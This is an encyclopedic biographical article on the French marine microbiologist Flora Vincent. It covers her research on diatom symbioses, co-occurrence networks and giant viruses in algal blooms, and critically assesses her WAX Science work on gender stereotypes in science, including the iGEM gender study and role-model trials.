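# Flora Vincent: marine microbiologist, co-founder of WAX Science and co-author of a book on gender bias in AI

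## Training in France and a doctorate on diatoms

Flora Vincent is a French marine microbiologist who leads a research group at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) in Heidelberg, Germany. She studies how single-celled organisms in the ocean live with, feed on and infect one another. In 2013 she and the biologist Aude Bernheim founded WAX Science, an association that promotes science free of gender stereotypes. In 2019 they published *L'intelligence artificielle, pas sans elles!* ("Artificial intelligence, not without women!"), a short book on how algorithms reproduce sexism.

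Vincent first trained as an agricultural engineer at AgroParisTech, a French graduate school, according to the Encyclopedia of the Environment's *VINCENT Flora*. The Weizmann Institute's *Ocean Blooms* (2021) describes two six-month stays abroad that followed: one at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology in Japan, where she worked on coral with a team of physicists, and one at an outpost of the French national research centre in French Polynesia, where she studied reef fish. She then returned to France for a doctorate in marine microbiology at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, which she received in 2016, according to EMBL. By 2018 she was a postdoctoral researcher at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, working on viruses that infect algae, and in September 2022 she became a group leader at EMBL. She still held that post in June 2025, when the Berlin arts centre HKW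 published a biographical note, *Flora Vincent* (2025).

### From the dive shop to plankton

In EMBL's *Welcome*, an interview from October 2022, Vincent traced her choice of field to scuba diving, which she began at the age of eight. She later spent her summers working in a dive shop and passed hours underwater identifying fish and algae or hanging around octopuses. She loved the ocean and had always liked science, and she called the story of how she came to marine science "very cliché". She took a while to pursue it because she thought she lacked "what it takes to be a scientist". She credited her luck in meeting the right people, some of them from the Tara Oceans programme, with helping her overcome this doubt.

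Vincent still doubted herself after the decision. She told EMBL that when a committee picked her for a job or a grant, she put it down to having the right boss, being nice or communicating well, rather than to her work. This is usually called impostor syndrome. A friend from outside science told her that her doubts were rather arrogant, because they implied that the committees could not judge candidates properly. Vincent called this the best advice she had received.

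The people from Tara Oceans also gave Vincent her subject. Phytoplankton are microscopic organisms that drift with the water and live by photosynthesis, as plants do. They form the base of the ocean food web and, according to EMBL's *Vincent Group*, account for about half of the photosynthesis on Earth. Diatoms are single-celled phytoplankton with cell walls made of silica, the main ingredient of glass. Researchers credit them with around 40 per cent of the organic matter produced by photosynthesis in the ocean. In a bloom, their biomass can rise a thousandfold in a few days.

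A litre of seawater can hold ten million protists, single-celled organisms with a nucleus, and a billion bacteria and similar cells. With so many neighbours, a diatom may be affected as much by the organisms around it as by the light and nitrate it gets. Some of these organisms live in symbiosis, a close and lasting association between different species. The association can help or harm the partners, so parasitism counts as symbiosis. EMBL puts the number of known symbioses among protists at fewer than 1,500, against roughly 130,000 protist species.

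Tara Oceans gave researchers a way to look for more of them. The programme samples plankton worldwide from the *Tara*, which oceanbites, a website about ocean research, describes as a 118-foot schooner. At each sampling station, the crew separates the plankton by size, preserves some for the microscope and keeps some for DNA analysis. Laboratories then read one short stretch of a gene that all protists and animals carry in slightly different versions. Each version serves as a barcode for a kind of organism, and the number of times it turns up (its "reads") gives a rough measure of abundance. Vincent's doctorate, which was part of this programme, examined how diatoms interact with other plankton. She published two papers on these interactions from the École Normale Supérieure, in 2018 and 2020. One begins with a single pair of cells and extends to the global ocean, while the other begins with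 global data, which are harder to relate to individual cells.

### A diatom wrapped around a ciliate

*The epibiotic life of the cosmopolitan diatom Fragilariopsis doliolus on heterotrophic ciliates* (Vincent, Colin and colleagues, 2018) describes a chain of diatoms curled into a barrel around a tintinnid. "Epibiotic" means that one organism lives on the surface of the other. A tintinnid is a ciliate, a single-celled predator that swims by beating rows of tiny hairs, and it lives inside a vase-shaped shell. The pair was first found in plankton that the *Tara* had collected in 2010 in the Benguela Current, off South Africa.

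The team first had to show that this was a living partnership, because some tintinnids cover their shells with empty diatom walls, perhaps after eating the contents. They stained the pairs with separate dyes for DNA, membranes and cell surfaces, and used the natural fluorescence of chlorophyll. They then built three-dimensional images with a confocal microscope, which scans a specimen with a laser. The diatoms' contents were intact, and nobody found a tintinnid inside a completely empty barrel. An electron microscope then showed the pattern of pores and the off-centre slit in the silica that identify the diatom as *Fragilariopsis doliolus*.

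The researchers then picked single pairs out of the sample under a microscope with a fine glass pipette, rinsed them, and sequenced the barcode gene of both partners. They searched for these barcodes in the Tara data from 126 stations and chose nine more stations where both partners were reasonably common. When they checked the preserved samples, they found the pair at all ten stations, in the Atlantic and the Pacific. They isolated 24 pairs from these samples for longer DNA sequences and got usable ones from 21 diatoms and 18 tintinnids, identifying both partners in 15 cases.

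The team found the diatom on seven genera of ciliates, five of them new as partners for this species. Genetic variants of the diatom paired freely with those of its most common partner, *Salpingella*. A French naturalist had reported the diatom on a tintinnid from the equatorial Pacific in 1935, and others had seen the pairing in the Southern Ocean in the 1990s. Vincent and colleagues added the DNA data, the map and the first film of the living pair. The film, shot in 2017 with plankton from the Brazilian coast, shows the ciliate swimming forwards and backwards with the diatoms attached.

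The diatom's main barcode had been one of the most abundant in the Tara data that nobody had matched to a species, with 414,113 reads across the 126 stations. Barcode counts cannot distinguish diatoms attached to a ciliate from diatoms on their own, so the team also counted cells. In the Benguela Current and off Peru they found some 40 to 50 pairs per litre of seawater. Up to 95 per cent of the *Salpingella* shells in a sample carried diatoms, and more than 74 per cent of the diatom chains could be attached to a tintinnid. But at two stations near the Galápagos both species were present in low numbers and rarely together, and at another Pacific station *Salpingella* lived without the diatom, so neither partner seems to need the other.

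The reason they pair up is less certain. Vincent and colleagues favour mutualism, a symbiosis that benefits both sides. The ciliate carries the diatom, which cannot swim, and the diatom serves as armour for the ciliate. They point out that the pairs occurred where copepods, small crustaceans that eat both partners, were more abundant. The pairs also occurred in nitrate-rich water, so the diatom is unlikely to join up mainly for nutrients. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from comparing places. Nobody tested whether copepods prefer bare tintinnids to armoured ones, and upwelling regions such as the Benguela have plenty of nutrients, diatoms and copepods anyway.

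### Diatoms as "selective segregators"

Picking out pairs with a pipette is slow and finds only partners that stay attached. In *Diatoms Are Selective Segregators in Global Ocean Planktonic Communities* (2020), Vincent and Chris Bowler, a biologist at the École Normale Supérieure who had also worked on the 2018 paper, tried to look at all of diatoms' relationships at once. They used a co-occurrence network that Lima-Mendez and colleagues had built in 2015 from Tara samples taken at 68 stations and two depths.

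Such a network starts as a table, with a row for each barcode, a column for each water sample, and the number of reads in each cell. The next step is to take two rows and ask whether their numbers rise and fall together. The scores that Vincent and Bowler report are Spearman correlations, which compare ranks instead of raw counts. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two organisms' ranks in sample $i$, and there are $n$ samples and no ties, the score is

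$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose a diatom has 900, 400, 50, 10 and 0 reads at five stations, and a copepod has 0, 20, 60, 300 and 700. Their ranks run in opposite order, so the squared differences between ranks add up to 40 and $\rho$ is −1. If the ranks had matched at every station, $\rho$ would be +1. Once every pair of rows has been scored this way, each score too strong to put down to chance becomes a line between the two organisms. A positive line (a "copresence") means the two tend to be abundant in the same samples, and a negative one (an "exclusion") means one tends to be scarce where the other is abundant.

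The whole network has 92,633 links between organisms, and about a quarter of them are negative. Diatoms have more negative links (2,249) than positive ones (2,120). They have about 3 per cent of all the positive links in the network and 9.5 per cent of the negative ones. Among the other major groups, only the polycystines, which also build silica skeletons, have more negative links than positive. Ecologists call such a group a "segregator". Diatoms only just qualify, with a surplus of 129 negative links, and their contrast with the rest of the network is more notable than the label.

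Vincent and Bowler call diatoms "selective" because the negative links also involve particular partners and vary among diatoms. Dinoflagellates (some of which eat diatoms), copepods and their relatives, and a group of parasites called Syndiniales each account for roughly 11 per cent of these links, and polycystines for another 6 per cent. That is more than random pairing would give, and two other groups of phytoplankton used as controls showed no such excess. In the diatom genus *Thalassiosira*, one of three barcodes accounted for 93 per cent of the negative links.

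These correlations do not show that diatoms drive off their enemies, or even that the organisms ever met. Two species can occur apart because one prefers cold water and the other warm, or one appears in spring and the other in autumn. Vincent and Bowler state that "exclusion" and "segregator" describe a pattern of abundance and imply no active process. They do not always keep to this, and later in the paper they propose that the pattern reflects an arms race between diatoms and their grazers, parasites and competitors, fought with silica walls, spines and toxins. An earlier conference talk had the causal claim in its title, *Diatoms structure plankton communities in the world's ocean by selective segregation*, and Bowler joked in his slides for OceanExt that diatoms "have few friends".

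The network's builders tested whether a third factor, such as phosphate, silicate or season, explained each link better than the two organisms did. For diatoms, it did in 566 cases, or 13 per cent. Vincent and Bowler take the other 87 per cent as a sign of how much biotic factors (the effects of living things on one another) matter. That seems too generous, because the test can only rule out conditions that somebody measured as the ship passed. A link that passes the test might still come from the previous week's weather or from a third organism that affects both.

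Blooms add to this problem, because the diatoms with the most negative links are largely ones whose numbers shoot up at a single station or in a few nutrient-rich regions. One barcode that bloomed at an Indian Ocean station has 226 exclusions. It may have bloomed because it keeps predators away, or because the water there suited it better than the others. The authors concede that they cannot rule out the environment, since light and nutrients also set off blooms. Pierella Karlusich, Cosnier and colleagues, again including Bowler, still described the drivers of diatom abundance as unclear when introducing their 2025 study, *Patterns and drivers of diatom diversity and abundance in the global ocean*.

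The most useful check in the 2020 paper compares its network with interactions biologists already knew about. Vincent and Bowler searched the literature up to November 2017 and built an open database of 1,533 known interactions between diatoms and other organisms, from more than 500 papers. Of these, only 178 could be tested, because the rest involved a partner with no barcode in the Tara data. The network contained 33 of the 178, or 18.5 per cent. Those 33 interactions correspond to 289 links in the network, about 6.5 per cent of all the links that involve diatoms.

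These numbers are low, and they may still slightly overstate the network's accuracy. A match required only the same two genera, not the same species, and the authors give no estimate of how many matches would occur by chance. But the literature is a poor standard for judging the network. More than half of the database consists of animals eating diatoms, much of it concerns fresh water, and only 72 entries involve bacteria, which make up 19 per cent of the diatom links in the network. The toxic genus *Pseudo-nitzschia* has 17 known interactions and 307 links in the network. A link with no match could be a discovery or an artefact, and it is impossible to tell which from the network alone.

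The missing 145 interactions are harder to excuse because both partners were in the data. Vincent had met this problem before, in the 2018 study, when she and her colleagues looked up their diatom and its ciliate in the same network. The network included the ciliate's barcode but did not link it to the diatom they had found wrapped around the ciliate.

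## Research on algal viruses at the Weizmann Institute and on diatoms at EMBL

Vincent could use the barcode network to find pairs of organisms that might affect each other, but not to see whether they did. At the Weizmann Institute, working with the marine biologist Assaf Vardi, she studied a viral infection that researchers can follow inside the cell. The host, *Emiliania huxleyi*, is a coccolithophore, a single-celled alga that covers itself in tiny chalk plates. Its blooms can spread over more than 100,000 square kilometres and turn the water milky before they collapse. Researchers have mostly blamed the collapse on EhV, a giant virus (one with an unusually large DNA genome) that specifically infects this alga.

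Vincent and Vardi explain the position behind this work in a 2023 essay, *Viral infection in the ocean*. They argue that nobody can fully understand what viruses do to the ocean without relating single infected cells to whole ecosystems. When an infected cell bursts, its contents feed bacteria near the surface, which breathe much of the carbon back out. But infected cells can also stick together and sink, taking their carbon into the deep sea. Biologists call the first route the viral shunt and the second the viral shuttle, and they do not know how much carbon follows each route. Measurements averaged over a whole bloom mostly reflect the majority of cells, so they can miss a few cells bursting early on or a few survivors that will seed a resistant population.

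Vincent and Vardi ask whether anyone can "really bridge scales" between the laboratory and the ocean. Laboratory experiments are repeatable but leave out most of the ocean's complexity, while samples from the open sea include all of it but are almost impossible to repeat. Their compromise is the mesocosm, a large enclosure of natural seawater in which researchers can follow or manipulate a plankton community. They also suggest identifying chemical signs of infection in the laboratory and then looking for them at sea. Dying *E. huxleyi* cells shed their chalk plates, which changes how the water scatters light, so satellites might one day map infection across a bloom. Researchers would first need a way to distinguish cells killed by the virus from cells that died of other causes.

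### Two genes in one cell

In *Visualizing active viral infection reveals diverse cell fates in synchronized algal bloom demise* (2021), Vincent, Sheyn and colleagues examined infection in individual cells. To use a gene, a cell first copies it into messenger RNA. The team made short strands of fluorescently dyed DNA that stick to the messenger RNA of a chosen gene. One strand is too faint to detect, so they used 47 for the viral gene and 48 for the algal one, each matching a different stretch of its gene's messenger RNA. Brighter cells contain more copies of that messenger RNA.

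The viral gene, *mcp*, encodes the protein shell of new viruses and becomes active late in the infection. The algal gene, *psbA*, encodes a photosynthetic protein that wears out quickly, so a healthy cell has to keep replacing it. A cell that glows for *mcp* is building viruses, and one that glows for *psbA* is probably still photosynthesising. As a check, the team treated some infected cells with an enzyme that destroys RNA. Most of the viral signal disappeared, so the probes were not simply sticking to viral DNA.

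In the laboratory they added five infectious viruses for every algal cell, enough to leave fewer than one cell in a hundred untouched if the viruses land at random. An imaging flow cytometer, which photographs cells one by one, recorded at least 50,000 cells per sample. Four hours after infection, 19 per cent of the cells had an active viral gene (another passage in the paper gives 24 per cent). The share reached 75 per cent at 24 hours and levelled off at 60 per cent between 32 and 48 hours before declining. The photosynthesis gene stayed active in 98 per cent of uninfected cells, but in the infected cultures the share of cells with the gene active fell to 12 per cent between 8 and 24 hours.

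Although the cells had all met the virus at about the same time, they were soon in four different states:

| Viral gene | Photosynthesis gene | When this state was common | Likely condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | On | Most cells in the first hour; uninfected cultures throughout | No visible infection |
| On | On | 24 per cent of cells at 4 hours | Infected and still photosynthesising |
| On | Off | 60 per cent at 24 hours | Late infection |
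| Off | Off | 20 per cent at 24 hours | Shutting down or dying, or an infection that stopped |

Vincent and her colleagues concluded from the cells with both genes on that a cell can release viruses without bursting. This was surprising because a virus like EhV is usually thought to multiply until the cell bursts. The number of viruses in the water began to rise between 4 and 8 hours, when every infected cell still had its photosynthesis gene on. The algae were not declining at that point, and few of them took up a dye that enters only through a damaged membrane. An electron microscope also showed viruses budding from an undamaged cell at 4 hours. Some cells also seem to die without producing any viruses, since late in the experiment those with both genes off tended to have damaged membranes.

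The micrograph is good evidence for budding, but it is less clear that budding explains the whole early rise. The cultures started with about 500,000 algae per millilitre and ended with 530 million viruses per millilitre, or roughly a thousand for each original alga. If 1% of the cells had burst early, they would have released about five million viruses per millilitre, and the loss of algae would hardly have shown in a count. Preparing the cells for the probes also kills them, so nobody followed a single cell from infection to death.

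The paper's claim about clumps is weaker. Up to 40 per cent of the algae in infected cultures ended up in sticky aggregates. At 8 hours, 75 per cent of these aggregates contained at least one infected cell, while 50 per cent of single cells were infected. The paper interprets this as an enrichment, and suggests that clumps trap new viruses and carry them down, away from the rest of the bloom. But if half of all cells are infected, a clump of two random cells has a 75 per cent chance of including an infected one, and a larger clump has a higher chance. These percentages therefore do not support the proposed defence, though it may be real.

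### A bloom that collapses with a quarter of its cells infected

In May and June 2018 the researchers used the method in a fjord near Bergen, Norway. They filled seven plastic bags, each four metres deep, with 11,000 litres of fjord water, added nutrients and waited for a bloom. The 2021 paper covers one of them, bag 4. The team used a third probe to identify *E. huxleyi* cells and examined more than 5,000 of them at each time point.

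On day 17, when the bloom peaked, 1.51 per cent of the cells were infected. On day 18, 23.22 per cent were infected and the bloom had begun to collapse. Infection did not exceed 27 per cent in any sample, so even during the collapse most cells present at any one time showed no active viral gene.

Vincent and colleagues offered several explanations. Bacteria, parasites and grazers may also have killed cells. Infected cells may have released chemical signals that made their uninfected neighbours self-destruct, which would fit the large number of cells with both genes off from day 19. A wave of infection may have passed through much of the population between the samples of days 17 and 18. Clumping could also have removed cells. The probe may have missed some infected cells, because *mcp* is a late gene and a cell in the first hours of infection looks healthy. A probe for an early gene might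 have found more.

The share of cells infected at one moment differs from the share that the virus eventually kills. Suppose a quarter of the living cells are infected at any moment and no new cells grow. If infected cells die within a day, fewer than a quarter of the original cells would be left after five days. If they take two days to die, about half would be left. The virus could therefore kill much of the bloom with only 25 per cent of cells infected at a time, provided that new infections keep replacing the old ones.

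Later work on the same experiment suggests that they do. In *Daily turnover of active giant virus infection during algal blooms*, Hevroni, Vincent and colleagues (2023) sequenced the messenger RNA of 12,000 individual algae. Sequencing covers many genes at once, so it can detect infections that a probe for one late gene would miss. They found infected cells while the bloom was still growing fast, and the percentage of cells in the early phase of infection stayed steady for several days. Cells were apparently being infected and dying every day, well before the bloom collapsed.

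Vardi told Advanced Science News, in *Surprisingly giant viruses keep algal blooms healthy*, that this turnover feeds bacteria on which the algae depend. But the sequencing measured infection, not the health of the bloom, and infection was heavier where blooms were weaker. Steven Wilhelm, a microbiologist at the University of Tennessee who was not involved, pointed out that 12,000 algae is about the number in one millilitre of that water.

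*Single-cell RNA-seq of the rare virosphere* (Fromm, Hevroni and colleagues, 2024), which Vincent also co-authored, used the Bergen samples to find out which other organisms giant viruses infect. A DNA virus that a cell has only eaten should make no messenger RNA, so viral messenger RNA inside a cell indicates infection, which a co-occurrence network cannot do. In 31 cells, the team could match the host to a single family of viruses. The clearest cases were katablepharids, little-studied swimming predators with no previously known virus. Of the 16,358 cells analysed, 67 were katablepharids, and 26 of those were infected.

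Vardi's laboratory also used the *mcp* probes in a study without Vincent. In *Cell-to-cell heterogeneity drives host–virus coexistence in a bloom-forming alga* (2024), Joffe, Kuhlisch and colleagues infected a culture of *E. huxleyi*, and 99.9 per cent of it died. The survivors grew back and coexisted with the virus. Most resisted infection, while a small minority were infected and produced viruses. The team then grew 74 cultures from single cells and found every degree of resistance. This helps explain why neither the alga nor the virus dies out, but not the collapse in Bergen, which resistant cells should have survived.

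### How much carbon an infected cell releases

Vincent, Gralka and colleagues (2023) compared all seven bags in *Viral infection switches the balance between bacterial and eukaryotic recyclers*. The bags started with the same water, but some developed heavy infections and others almost none. Two heavily infected bags ended up with as much as 90 per cent fewer algae than the rest, but the blooms in bags 1 and 3 also declined, with little or no virus. The algae started to decline in every bag after the researchers stopped adding nutrients on day 17. In bag 4, infection jumped the next day, so lack of nutrients may have killed some of its cells too. The bags with little virus also had up to six times as many ciliates, which may have eaten the algae.

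The study's main estimate is that infection raises the carbon each cell releases by a factor of two to four. It covers two materials that help carbon sink: the chalk of the plates, and a sticky gel of sugars that glues particles together. The team measured the gel in each bag over time, but many organisms produce it and some of it decays or sinks. They therefore modelled it as a running total:

$$G_t = (1-d)\,G_{t-1} + a_E E_t + a_N N_t + a_P P_t$$

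Here $G_t$ is the amount of gel at time $t$, and $d$ is the fraction lost since the previous measurement. $E_t$ is the number of *E. huxleyi* cells, $N_t$ and $P_t$ are the numbers of cells in two other size classes of phytoplankton, and each $a$ is the gel produced per cell. The best fit had $d = 0.12$, and $a_E$ was more than twice as high in the most infected bag as in the uninfected ones. A similar model for chalk gave a rise from about 1 to 2 picomoles per cell per day. This rise is the twofold figure, and it is averaged over infected and uninfected cells.

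To estimate how much gel an infected cell makes, the team assumed that an uninfected cell makes the same amount in every bag, and took that amount from bags 1 and 3. The team had used probes to measure the share of infected cells, which peaked at 10 per cent in bag 2 and 25 per cent in bag 4. To account for the measured gel, an infected cell would have to produce four times as much as an uninfected one. The chalk model gave the same factor.

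The fourfold figure depends heavily on the count of infected cells. If a fraction $f$ of the cells is infected and each makes $I$ times the normal amount, average output rises by a factor of $1 + f(I-1)$. With $f = 0.25$ and $I = 4$, that is 1.75. If the late-gene probe had missed half the infections, $f$ would be 0.5, and an $I$ of only 2.5 would give the same average. $I$ would also be lower if uninfected neighbours released more gel in response to chemical signals, which the 2021 paper suggested they might receive. Neither problem affects the twofold average, although it comes from only seven bags. The team could not measure how much carbon reached the deep sea using four-metre bags.

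The collapse also fed an unexpected group, the thraustochytrids, which are single-celled organisms that absorb dissolved food much as fungi do. They were undetectable during an earlier bloom in the bags, but as *E. huxleyi* died they rose to more than 400 cells per millilitre, and their total mass rivalled that of the bacteria. Their share grew fastest where there was the most virus. Samples from a North Atlantic bloom showed the same pattern, with more thraustochytrids and less bacterial growth late in the infection.

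### Back to diatoms at EMBL

Vincent kept working on this question when she started her own group in 2022. According to EMBL, one of the group's aims is to find out whether parasites of diatoms compete with bacteria for the carbon that diatoms leak. The group also estimates that half of all diatom symbioses are still undiscovered, and wants to know how a diatom and a swimming partner come to live as one body. The partnership Vincent studied for her doctorate is hard to experiment on because nobody can grow it in the laboratory.

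The group has therefore chosen another diatom, *Chaetoceros*, and hopes to make it a standard laboratory organism. According to EMBL's *The Chaetoceros Diatom as an Ecologically Relevant Model System*, it is the most common and diverse genus of diatoms in the ocean. It lives as single cells or in chains, has bacteria, viruses and other single-celled organisms as partners, and grows strongly in response to warming. A single genus is still a limited model, since close relatives within one genus had very different numbers of negative links in Vincent's 2020 network.

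Fieldwork continued through TREC, an expedition along Europe's coasts that EMBL led from March 2023 with the Tara Oceans Foundation and a European network of marine stations. It was to cover more than 120 sites and study how climate change affects the zone where land meets sea. Vincent helped coordinate the sampling and sailed on the *Tara* as chief scientist between Bilbao and Cádiz. The expedition also had a mobile laboratory. In EMBL's *Symbiosis in marine unicellular eukaryotes*, the group calls having such advanced equipment on the shore "a dream come true". When the ship and laboratory worked side by side, researchers on the ship sampled the whole microbial community and those in the laboratory examined living diatoms from it.

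Diatoms are hard to examine because their silica walls keep out many of the dyes and antibodies that biologists use to label parts of a cell. *Diatom ultrastructural diversity across controlled and natural environments* (Flori, Mikus and colleagues, 2025), a *Current Biology* paper from Vincent's group and Gautam Dey's at EMBL, describes a way around this. The researchers freeze the cells quickly to preserve their structure, then use expansion microscopy, in which a cell sits in a gel that swells in water and pulls its contents apart evenly. At fourfold expansion, an ordinary light microscope can separate details about four times closer together than usual. The method worked on both laboratory cultures and wild diatoms, including samples from TREC, so biologists can use it to compare the insides of many species, including ones that nobody has grown.

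In July 2025, Vincent and five colleagues spent a month running a mesocosm experiment in Vigo, Spain, with the local university and the mobile laboratory. They wanted to learn how marine heatwaves affect natural phytoplankton at the molecular and cellular level. EMBL's *Lab news* announced the experiment but did not report any results.

Vincent is also one of many co-authors on *The 100 Diatom Genomes Project* (Mock, Bilcke and colleagues, September 2026), whose first author is Thomas Mock of the University of East Anglia. The project aims to sequence the genomes and active genes of 100 species from across the diatom family tree. Until now, such work has concentrated on a handful of species, according to the Marine Biological Association's *Decoding diatom diversity*. The preliminary results indicate that sequencing on this scale is feasible.

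### Public work on the ocean

Vincent's group treats outreach as a core part of a scientist's job. It was on the core editorial team of the Plankton Manifesto, which was led by the UN Global Compact, the UN's initiative for responsible business. The manifesto promotes plankton-based responses to the environmental crisis. At its launch webinar for the 79th UN General Assembly, Vincent explained how scientists study plankton. She has also worked with the sound artist Antoine Bertin on an immersive lecture, and with Emmanuelle Houssais on *Petite Etoile*, a children's story about a girl called Flora who meets a fish larva and grows up to be a marine biologist.

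In 2025 Vincent was one of five winners of the Planet Earth Award, according to EMBL's *Flora Vincent receives Planet Earth Award*. The award comes from the Alliance of World Scientists, a group of more than 26,000 scientists that campaigns on climate and the environment. The Alliance's director, William Ripple, praised her for "bridging molecular science and ecological research". EMBL also mentioned her part in TREC and her public engagement.

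## WAX Science and the path to a book on AI

Vincent was still a student when she began campaigning about gender in science. In the summer of 2012, the European Commission released a video called "Science: It's a Girl Thing" to encourage young women to pursue scientific careers. According to *Science*, a 2012 blog post on The Mary Sue, the video came close to parodying its own purpose and met a significant backlash. That November, the European Gender Summit ran a video contest called "Science It's your thing", which Vincent's team won with a doodle video. She and Aude Bernheim founded WAX Science in March 2013.

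According to Dale's *WAX Science* (2014), Bernheim, like Vincent, studied at AgroParisTech and at the Center for Research and Interdisciplinarity in Paris. She worked with Vincent on most of the projects described below, from the association's first ones to the book on AI.

### Humour instead of moralising

Vincent says in *Introducing WAX Science in France* that the association had two aims, to promote science to young people and to promote gender diversity within it. The second aim arose when volunteers went into high schools to talk about science and noticed how many stereotypes pupils held about scientific studies and jobs. Vincent wanted the response to be "fun, off beat", and the campaigns "intriguing and original" rather than moralising or aggressive. The team therefore included designers, journalists and social scientists as well as scientists and engineers. She also wanted to leave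 what she called "our ecosystem of gender in science" and work with people in open science, professional equality and technology.

WAX Science's first product was a website, which went online in May 2013 with interviews, articles on art and science, and videos about stereotypes. Anyone could submit an article, and volunteers did the rest of the work. In *WAX Science has a new website*, Mounce (2013) told an open-science mailing list about the site and its crowdfunding appeal. A project called 1000 Ambassadors recruited adults, taught them about stereotypes in science and asked them to spread the word. The volunteers also entered a government contest for International Women's Day. They did not win, but the Ministry for Women's Rights put up one of their posters, which showed a couch.

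Vincent also mentioned a planned app that would map the share of women and men at scientific conferences. There is no sign that the association ever released it.

### Counting women in iGEM

The best-documented project is a study of iGEM, an international synthetic biology competition in which student teams engineer living things. In 2013 Bernheim was on the Paris Bettencourt team, which was working on tuberculosis. The team learned that the disease kills two men for every woman, and began to wonder about bias in its own field. Bernheim and four teammates designed the study, and Vincent, as president of WAX Science, helped them analyse the results.

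The Paris Bettencourt iGEM team's *Gender Study* (2013) compiled a database of 662 teams from five years of the competition and counted the women in each. If a name was ambiguous, the study used a photograph from that team's website or, if there was none, whichever sex appeared more often in an image search for the name.

Women made up 37 per cent of team members, a share that barely changed between years or continents. Their share among instructors was about half that. The students also looked at 50 synthetic biology laboratories, where women were 33 per cent of the staff but only 18 per cent of the heads. These results contradicted the students' expectation that a young field would be free of old gender imbalances.

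The share of women among speakers tripled between the first and the fifth of the field's main conferences. Bernheim explained in Scientific American's *Diversity Correlates With Success* that a foundation had taken over organising these conferences and was making a deliberate effort.

That headline refers to the finding that prize-winning teams were 45 per cent female, compared with 37 per cent for all teams. The difference is probably not due to chance ($p$ = 0.035). Bernheim took it as evidence that "we do better science when we work together". But the students also scored every team on its medals and prizes, and across all teams, the team's age and size predicted this score while the share of women did not. The share of women mattered only among the most successful teams, which scored more than 20 points compared with an average of about 7.

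Team size could explain the whole gap, because larger teams also had more women. If half of all teams were small and 29 per cent female, and the other half were large and 45 per cent female, the average would be 37 per cent. If only large teams won prizes, the winners would be 45 per cent female even if women made no difference to winning. The real pattern was surely less extreme, but the comparison of winners with everyone else does not correct for team size.

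The study did affect iGEM. Bernheim's team presented it to more than 700 people at the European round, and the next year iGEM (2014) showcased it alongside advice on recruiting mixed teams. The competition's diversity committee traces its work on gender to the study, according to iGEM's *Gender Diversity* (2020). Kahl and Sison report in *iGEMers as agents of change for gender equity in STEM* that just over half of the student members were women by 2023. Women made up 42 per cent of the judges but only 25 per cent of the scientists in charge of teams.

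Bernheim had told Scientific American that people who know about biases and stereotypes "will be less likely to convey and tolerate them". Besides raising awareness, iGEM recruited women as judges, recommended balanced teams, created an award for inclusive teams and provided child care at the final. Nobody can say how much of the rise came from these measures, but they are at least as plausible a cause as awareness.

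### Do role models help?

The association set out its views most fully in an action kit for students, made with Animafac, a French network of student associations. Vincent was one of the kit's four writers. *Les découvreuses anonymes* ("The anonymous women discoverers"), by Bernheim, Camier and colleagues, attributes the shortage of girls in science to stereotypes and to the invisibility of women who succeed there. It asks readers to name a female scientist other than Marie Curie.

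The kit accompanied an exhibition of posters. Each poster has a drawing and a question on the front, such as what Kevlar is used for today, and the story of a woman scientist on the back. In one game, "Où est Charline ?", modelled on *Where's Wally?*, players look for the one woman in a collage of men. Student activists can wear a fluorescent moustache to make the point that men are more visible in science. When someone says that women simply don't want to do science, the advice is to stay calm and ask, "What do you mean by that?"

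The French education ministry surveyed nearly 9,000 high-school pupils and found that stereotypes were common but played only a marginal role in girls' decisions, according to Café pédagogique's *Changer les maths pour plus d'égalité entre filles et garçons en sciences ?* (2018). Taste for science and self-confidence mattered more. Years of stereotypes could themselves have shaped a girl's tastes and confidence, so this is weaker evidence against WAX Science than it seems.

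An experiment gives better evidence on role models. In *How Effective are Female Role Models in Steering Girls towards STEM?* (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), Breda, Grenet and colleagues (2023) evaluated a programme run by the L'Oréal Foundation, which also helped to fund the research. A woman with a scientific job visited a class for an hour, showed two short videos that challenged stereotypes, and talked about her career. The trial involved 56 women and 19,451 pupils at 98 high schools in the Paris region. Half of the classes were randomly assigned a visit, and the researchers then used official records to see what the pupils went on to study.

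| Girls' choice for the following year | Share without a visit | Change with a visit (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Science track, chosen at about 15 | 35.5% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Any STEM degree, chosen at about 17 | 28.9% | +2.0 (not significant) |
| Selective STEM programme | 11.0% | +3.1 |
| Male-dominated STEM programme | 16.6% | +3.4 |
| Selective STEM programme, girls in the top half in maths | 19% | +6.5 |

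The visits had no effect on the younger girls. Among girls in the final year of the science track, they changed the choices of those who were already good at maths, and moved about one girl for every two classes into a selective or male-dominated programme, a large effect for a one-hour visit. The effects on boys were small and not significant, but the trial was too small to establish that boys and girls responded differently.

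Of the 56 visitors, 35 worked for L'Oréal and 21 were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. Visits by the L'Oréal employees raised girls' enrolment in selective programmes by 5.4 points, while visits by the young researchers had no detectable effect. This is awkward for WAX Science, because Vincent and Bernheim were themselves young researchers for much of this period. The visitors chose their own schools, so this comparison is less reliable than the main result, although the two groups met similar pupils.

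As a side effect, the visits made pupils more aware that women are scarce in science, and some seem to have looked for a reason. Among the younger boys, the share who agreed that "women do not really like science" rose from 20 to 30 per cent. Breda and colleagues found that the most effective visitors made scientific careers attractive without dwelling on how few women have them. A game about finding the only woman in a crowd of men emphasises that scarcity, though nobody has tested its effect.

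The visits improved girls' view of scientific jobs and, in the final year, their interest in having one. They had no significant effect on girls' taste for science or their confidence in maths, although the ministry's survey would suggest that the visits worked by changing these.

The sociologist Clémence Perronnet is more sceptical of the approach. Between 2013 and 2017, she followed a scheme that combined weekly science workshops with role models, inclusive language and discussion of stereotypes in two primary schools and a middle school in Lyon. She interviewed about 50 children, including a control group. In *Éduquer à l'égalité filles/garçons en sciences*, she reports no visible difference between children who took part and those who did not, or between the start and the end.

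Four years of workshops seem to have had less effect than a single hour in Paris, but the two studies are hard to compare. The Lyon children were much younger, and an effect on three girls in a hundred would be too small to detect among 50 children. Perronnet also found that some teachers resisted the scheme and that its designers had not thought enough about equality, so the scheme may have been a poor test of the idea.

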